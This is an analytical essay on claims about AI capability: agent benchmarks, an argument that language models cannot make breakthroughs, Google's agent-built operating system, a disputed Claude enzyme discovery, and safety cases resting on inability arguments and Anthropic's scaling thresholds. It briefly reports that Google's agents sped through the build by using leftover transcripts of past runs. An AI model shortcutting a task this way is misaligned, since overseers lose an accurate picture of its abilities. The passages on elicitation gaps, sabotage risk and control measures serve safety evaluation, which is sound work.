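| Download "all the fiber data for Iowa" | 0% |
| Find out how many locations in Iowa gained fibre each year between December 2022 and December 2024 | 0% |

A person could complete the third task in 55 seconds, while the agents spent around seven minutes on it and failed. Lovin and Wallsten conclude that "fundamental capability barriers remain" and that agents fail completely when they have to download several files.

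The paper's own results contradict the claim about several files. The last task also required data from several years, but its prompt gave the dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 downloaded all three years in every run, though it kept forgetting this and downloading them again. Averaged over the five agents, about 55% of runs obtained all three years. So most of these agents could download several files. On the third task, they generally misunderstood what the user wanted, taking "all the fiber data" to mean the latest release.

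This also weakens the study's finding that clearer instructions hardly matter. That finding comes from comparing the first two tasks, which both ask for a single file. For older files, mentioning the years seems to have mattered a great deal. Lovin and Wallsten say that the only reliable way to get earlier years may be to list every release, and point out that this defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

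The zero for the analysis is more convincing, but it applies to a narrow kind of agent. Google's agent could only browse the web, so it could not do the analysis. Claude 3.7 and 4.5 never got past downloading. OpenAI's agent and Claude 4 sometimes opened one of the huge files in a spreadsheet program, but they did no real analysis, and no agent tried to write a script. Lovin and Wallsten did not test agents that work through a command line, which they call a promising area for future study, so the task was untried for those agents. Three months later, Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler, so the command-line agents of the time could probably have written a script to compare three tables.

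Even for the agents in the study, 25 failures in 25 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 11%. The study is good evidence that screen-reading agents were unreliable at routine data work in late 2025. But justifying the word "impossible" in the title would require a reason why no attempt could succeed. Lovin and Wallsten also found that the rate of outright failure on the easiest task fell from 76% for Claude 3.5 to 4% for Claude 4.5 in about a year, which fits poorly with the idea of a fundamental barrier.

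### An argument that architecture rules out breakthroughs

Neither of these studies tried to prove the last step of the sceptic's chain. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, does try. The paper appeared in the journal *Strategy Science* in March 2026, and its argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns to predict the next token, so it gives high probability to whatever its training data contain most often.
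2. The methods for choosing a token from these probabilities mostly drop the unlikely options.
3. A breakthrough contradicts what most of the data say, so it is among the unlikely options.
4. Language models with the current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

McBride's main example is the first iPhone. In 2006, the industry believed that a phone needed physical keys, a removable battery, a plastic screen and a lightweight operating system, and Apple rejected all these beliefs at once. McBride argues that a language model trained on the text of 2006 would have suggested something like an improved BlackBerry, and that a model trained on the physics of 1905 would have repeated Newton and missed relativity. McBride reports no test of either thought experiment.

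In the paper, McBride grants that models do routine calculations well and have reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. But he thinks much of this success comes from recombining patterns rather than from "the construction of genuinely new mathematical arguments".

Several mathematical results from 2026 count against this view. In May, two months after the paper came out, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In October, OpenAI's run on 4,000 problems produced hundreds of results, and AI systems from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That refutation is the hardest result for McBride to explain, because the hypothesis was the kind of consensus he says a language model must repeat. Computer scientists had built a large literature on it, and the models' training text must have treated it as probably true far more often than as false.

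The argument's third step is wrong because an unlikely conclusion doesn't require unlikely wording. A model's probabilities depend on everything it has written so far, so each line of a proof can be a fairly natural continuation of the lines before it, even if nobody expected the last one. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, whether or not those answers are common. McBride describes a different kind of reinforcement learning, which relies on human feedback, and credits it with making answers more helpful and polite and reducing false statements.

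He considers one objection, that a user can tell a model to reject an accepted theory, and answers that the user would not know which theory to reject. This is much less of a problem in mathematics, where an agent can try to refute many accepted conjectures and a proof checker will show which attempt worked.

One reply in McBride's defense is that the claim covers only the current architecture of language models, whereas the systems of 2026 also had tools, long runs and sometimes thousands of agents. This is true, but the models inside those systems still produced text one token at a time. If that ruled out breakthroughs, the extra parts should not have been enough to make them possible.

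Another reply is that the results of 2026 may all show *combinatorial* creativity, which mixes familiar ideas, rather than *transformational* creativity, which changes the rules, as relativity did. McBride takes this distinction from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Some of the results probably are combinatorial, and none is obviously comparable to relativity. But the paper also played down the models' ability to construct new mathematical arguments, which is much less demanding than transformational creativity. And McBride says that no benchmark for transformational creativity exists, so a defender could classify any future success as combinatorial after the fact.

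The best reply is to concede the point about mathematics and keep the one about strategy. Lean can pick one good proof out of a thousand, but a company cannot launch a thousand phones to find one good design. If nobody can tell a brilliant unpopular idea from a bad one until years later, repeated attempts are of little use, and models have also been poor at choosing the better of two research proposals. This seems to me to describe the difficulty correctly, but the difficulty comes from the lack of a checker and would affect any system, including a human strategist. It makes strategic breakthroughs hard to produce and harder to recognise, but not infeasible for a transformer.

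### An operating system for $917

Companies more often use the enthusiast's chain. Google (2026) announced in May that a team of agents had built a working operating system "from a single prompt". The agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. The project used 93 subagents, 15,314 calls to the model and more than 2.6 billion tokens, which would cost $916.92 at list price. The operating system could run FreeDoom, a free version of the video game Doom.

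The same announcement contains most of the qualifications. Google says the instructions came to "many thousands of lines". The agents finished the first complete build suspiciously fast because they had found conversations from past runs that the team had forgotten to delete. The team then added safeguards against cheating and reran the task. The finished system lacks hardware support for floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers), sandboxing and complex multi-threading, all of which are standard in modern operating systems.

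Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues call the "single prompt" misleading. They ask how many attempts the instructions took to write, whether the team had tuned the scaffold to this task, and what counted as human intervention. Google did not publish the instructions, code or logs, so outsiders cannot check any of this. It also did not report whether the agents had copied existing code. Simple operating systems are a common student project, with many examples online.

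The criticism of the prompt may be slightly unfair. Google's thousands of lines appear to be standing instructions for the agents, such as the roles of a manager, a coder and an auditor, and customers can run the same team on their own projects. If so, a user might type only one request, but much of the credit would belong to the scaffold, and the cost would include developing it. The earlier runs are also part of the cost. Google mentions past runs, a run that cheated and a fresh run, which makes at least four, and the $916.92 covers only the last.

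The first step of the chain holds if the success condition is "a basic operating system that runs Doom", although the possible copying makes it unclear how much the agents worked out for themselves. The next step is weaker, because a success rate can't be calculated from one reported success among an unknown number of runs. But Google says the agents also built a photo editor, a messaging app and a game-playing AI, which is some evidence that the scaffold is not specific to operating systems.

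Hardly any evidence supports the last step, from a student project to a modern operating system. A commercial system has to work with thousands of devices and resist attackers, and no simple test like running Doom shows whether it does. Google does not claim that more agents could build such a system, and it calls the results usable starting points. But it also writes that multi-week projects by agents are "around the corner", and a reader could easily infer that more agents would be enough.

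Rabanser and colleagues still count the project as evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. That is a sensible reading, but without the logs it relies on Google's account of how often a person had to step in.

### Who found the enzymes?

A dispute over a biology finding was also about how much humans had helped. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. The company described it as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that, by early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

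Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the reported discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing that work with Claude. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

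These doubts are separate, and Anthropic's answer deals with only one. If the Copenhagen data had reached the agents, the discovery would be a case of memory. If it had not, but Anthropic's biologists told the agents which enzyme families to examine and what an interesting pattern would look like, the agents did a huge search quickly and people supplied the idea. That ability would still be valuable, but it would not support the claim that Claude can make discoveries by itself.

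The overlap with the Copenhagen work suggests that the pattern is real, since two groups found it. To determine who deserves the credit, outsiders would need the agents' instructions and logs, and a record of the searches that found nothing. Even a fully independent discovery would not prove the enthusiast's last step. A computer can find a pattern in a database in 21 hours, but learning what an enzyme does requires laboratory experiments, which extra agents do not speed up in the same way.

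### Why researchers overstate failure

Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate success, but researchers sometimes exaggerate failure, even though they gain little from a weak product. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), an essay on research into language technology, Samuel Bowman argued that researchers often play down what their systems can do in order to counter hype, and that this well-meant habit has produced many false statements about the technology's limits.

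One of his examples is a 2017 study in which adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage caused programs to answer questions about the passage incorrectly. Later papers kept citing the study as evidence about current systems, although newer models did much better on the same test. Bowman worried that such mistakes cost researchers their credibility when they warn about real harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. The mistakes also leave people less prepared for more powerful systems.

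Hype may do more damage than careless claims of failure, since companies have far larger audiences than academics and somebody who trusts a weak system can get hurt today. This is a good reason to check claims of success strictly. It doesn't justify careless claims of failure, because a reader who catches a critic in one false "cannot" may stop believing the true ones.

I suspect timing matters at least as much as motive. A report that a model succeeded stays true, and later models usually keep the ability, but a reported failure can be out of date before the paper appears in print. McBride's paper came out ten months after he submitted it in May 2025. Much of his evidence on logical rules comes from a 2023 study in which models could decode a text whose letters had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a common cipher, but not one whose letters had been shifted two. The study was a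 good demonstration of how those models depended on familiar examples, but it is old evidence in a paper about what the architecture can ever do. An author who honestly cites the published record will therefore tend to describe AI as weaker than it is, even without intending to counter hype.

### The record of past forecasts

Recent expectations of AI have generally been too low. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on general questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached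 $100 billion by July. Todd himself was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

This record is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of "not for many years", especially about a benchmark. But there are several problems with arguing that, because sceptics have been wrong so often, the next claim that AI can't do something must be wrong too.

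The forecasts cover only eighteen months, and they all depend on the same burst of progress. If forecasters misjudged that progress, they would have been wrong about many questions together, so their misses are not independent evidence. Over longer periods, forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, overestimated it in 1965 when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

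The questions were also about benchmark scores and revenue, because forecasters like questions with a number and a date. Nobody can score a forecast about whether AI has good judgement in business strategy, so errors in forecasting FrontierMath results are a poor guide to whether it does.

Finally, false claims that agents cannot do something are easier to notice than true ones. News outlets report it when an agent does something that people called impossible, but nobody reports that agents still cannot do a task that really is infeasible, such as solving the halting problem. A list of refuted claims can therefore grow every month without showing what share of all such claims are false.

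## Decisions that rest on a claim that AI cannot do something

Companies use claims about what a model cannot do to decide whether to release it, and a wrong claim can do more harm there than in a public argument. The *inability argument* is that a model is safe to release because, even without safeguards, it cannot do a given harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists this argument with three alternatives: that control measures would prevent a catastrophe, that the model could do great harm but behaves well, and that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety.

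Developers have relied mostly on the claim that their AI cannot do something, often without spelling out the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out that argument for cyberattacks. It provides a template for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries also use safety cases.

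### From a danger to a test score

The template connects a broad claim about safety to particular test results:

1. The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. The developer lists ways an attack could happen, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, somebody without technical expertise might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
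3. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the danger, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. Testers find out how well non-experts and apprentices do on these tasks without the model, and set a threshold.
5. Testers show that the model, or a non-expert using it, stays below the threshold.

The argument holds even if the attack is feasible for the model, as long as the attack stays so hard that the model gives the attacker little help.

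Developers can start by testing whether a model can help with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks get harder for models in roughly the same order as for people, which is often false. For example, Claude models can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem but still get some questions wrong that most people find easy.

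*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that a system has not crossed any of several "red lines". Both papers present their arguments as illustrations, and neither claims that filling in the template would prove a model safe.

### Four premises

The inability argument works only if four things are true:

1. The tests cover the danger.
2. Elicitation was strong enough to show what the model can do.
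3. Nobody outside the company will get much more out of the model.
4. The margin below the threshold is large enough to outlast later improvements.

A developer's tests may not cover every method of attack. The developer may not know about them all, partly because governments keep some secret, and it has a commercial reason to choose tests on which the model does badly. The largest gap is new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for. For these, Goemans and colleagues give up on showing inability and rely on watching for new attacks after release, with a plan to take the model offline. They admit that the harm might come too quickly for this to work, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A company that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw them.

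**Elicitation.** Under the template, testers in the most demanding cases should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain, and should have outsiders review the transcripts. Even then, a failed test leaves some chance that the model has the ability. Fine-tuning can also miss an ability if the examples show a method that does not suit the model.

Outsiders may be able to get more out of a model than its testers did. A government might fine-tune it on a private database of software weaknesses the developer has never seen. People who find a better scaffold may keep it to themselves, and an attacker with more money can pay for a larger token budget than the testers allowed. AISI therefore considers the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers when it plans elicitation. Evidence that a model is no use to a lone amateur may not be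 enough to show that it is no use to a national intelligence agency.

A released model's weights may stay the same for years while the software around it improves. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin, so that a model can get somewhat better without becoming dangerous. It is difficult to say how large the margin should be. A margin of 20 points, for example, would not have covered the 36 points GPT-6 Astra gained on ARC-AGI-3 from a better scaffold. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments might help forecast future abilities, which would give developers some basis for choosing a margin.

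Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as either true or false, but suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If each of the four premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%, so four fairly convincing premises can add up to an unconvincing argument. The remaining 34% is not the probability that the model is dangerous, because a harmless model can have a faulty safety case.

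Arguments that a model cannot do something also stop working as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, allows for this in its recommendations on sabotage by AI systems. As long as sabotage is only plausible, a developer's case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need other evidence, such as restrictions on what the model can access and tests of whether it tends to deceive people.

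### Three standards of proof

Before taking precautions, a company has to decide how much evidence of danger it requires.

| Standard | What meets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown | The model does the harmful task, or a close substitute, in a test | Precautions may come too late |
| Ability not ruled out | Tests leave a real chance that the model has the ability | Precautions also fall on harmless models |
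| Ability expected soon | Trends or forecasts point to the ability in a coming model | The forecast may be wrong, and outsiders may be unable to check it |

If a company waits to add further safeguards until somebody has shown that the model has the ability, the burden of proof is on those who fear the model. If it adds them whenever it cannot rule the ability out, those who want to release the model without them must show that it lacks the ability.

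### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Its policy at the time required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was far enough below this threshold.

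Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the test tasks. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, though it had not determined that the model needed them.

The rule did not require stricter safeguards for every new model. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Sonnet 3.7 but did not come close to the threshold, and Anthropic ruled out the need for even stricter safeguards on Opus 4. The precautions were fairly narrow. Separate models screened users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a small range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Other measures made the weights harder to steal. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if further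 tests showed that the model did not need them.

Further testing did not settle the question for later models. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic kept taking precautions, but acknowledged that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

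### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one. The automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. If a normal year's improvements have the same effect as 9 times as much computing power, two years' improvements have the same effect as about 81 times as much.

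In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR then saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

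On 9 November, Anthropic published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are consistent, because a company can expect a doubling that no current model has produced.

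There is good reason to act on expectations here, because by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November version of its filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the material because the information could speed up its competitors. That is reasonable, but it leaves the public to take the company's word. The company's motives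 do not help much in judging the forecast. Investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up, but meeting the threshold also creates work, including logging all critical AI development and publishing reports for outside review.

Some readers thought the observed evidence was already enough. Four days before Anthropic's statement, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

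### One estimate, two decisions

The same uncertain evidence can justify both restricting a model because it may be dangerous and refusing to rely on it because it may not be good enough. These decisions can be consistent because some mistakes can do much more harm than others.

Suppose that after testing there is still a 20% chance that a model can find serious weaknesses in the software that runs power stations. Its developer can add a filter that blocks requests to find them, for $1 million. If the model can find them, the filter prevents an average of $50 million of damage, including cases where nobody misuses the model. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, so the filter is well worth its cost.

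Meanwhile, a power company with access to the unfiltered model wonders whether to let it replace the people who check its software. This saves $1 million if the model has the ability. If it does not, the weaknesses it misses cost $10 million on average. The expected result is

0.2 × $1 million − 0.8 × $10 million = −$7.8 million,

so the company should keep its human experts.

In general, let p be the chance that the model has the ability. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worthwhile if pL > C, or p > C/L. If relying on the model brings a gain of G when it has the ability and a loss of D when it does not, relying on it is worthwhile if p > D/(G + D). In the example, the filter is worthwhile if p is above 2%, and replacing the experts is worthwhile only if p is above about 91%. For any estimate in between, it makes sense to add the filter and keep the experts.

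The gap is probably wider in practice, because an attacker may need to find only one weakness, while the company's defenders need to find nearly all of them.

### When "not ruled out" restricts too much

Nobody has tested for most conceivable dangers, and an AI's failure at a dangerous task never completely rules out the danger. If we restricted systems for every danger that hadn't been ruled out, somebody could block almost any useful system by naming a danger that nobody had tested for.

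For example, if somebody estimates the possible damage at $100 billion instead of $50 million, the $1 million filter is worthwhile even if the chance that the model has the ability is only one in 100,000. No realistic test could show that the chance is lower than that. But if the filter also stopped thousands of companies from finding weaknesses in their own software, at a cost of $20 million, then with the original $50 million estimate it would be worthwhile only if there were at least a 40% chance that the model had the ability.

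Goemans and colleagues leave the benefits of AI out of their template because they assume that whoever decided how much risk is acceptable already considered them. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic called it "inevitable" that its safeguards on Opus 4 would wrongly block some requests, and it allowed vetted customers to apply for exemptions.

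The most drastic restriction is to stop development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is about competition rather than the evidence, but it shows how hard it is for a company to keep a promise to stop whenever it lacks proof of safety.

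People who favour precautions and people who worry about needless restrictions also disagree about what evidence is enough. Under the template for cyberattacks, a developer can release a model without extra safeguards if thorough elicitation and independent review show that the model stays well below the threshold on the easiest harmful tasks. If the results are unclear, the safeguards stay. The second group would ask for evidence of danger, such as a trial in which beginners do better at a risky laboratory task with the model than without it. Such a trial would be much more convincing than a biology quiz, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the results may come too late for the decision about that model.

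More burdensome restrictions should therefore require more evidence. A narrow filter that imposes little burden is reasonable when tests cannot rule out a serious danger. Withholding a useful model from everybody should require more, including a specific account of how the harm would happen and a test that could show the model does not pose that danger. Without such a test, the developer could not get the restriction lifted even if the model were harmless.
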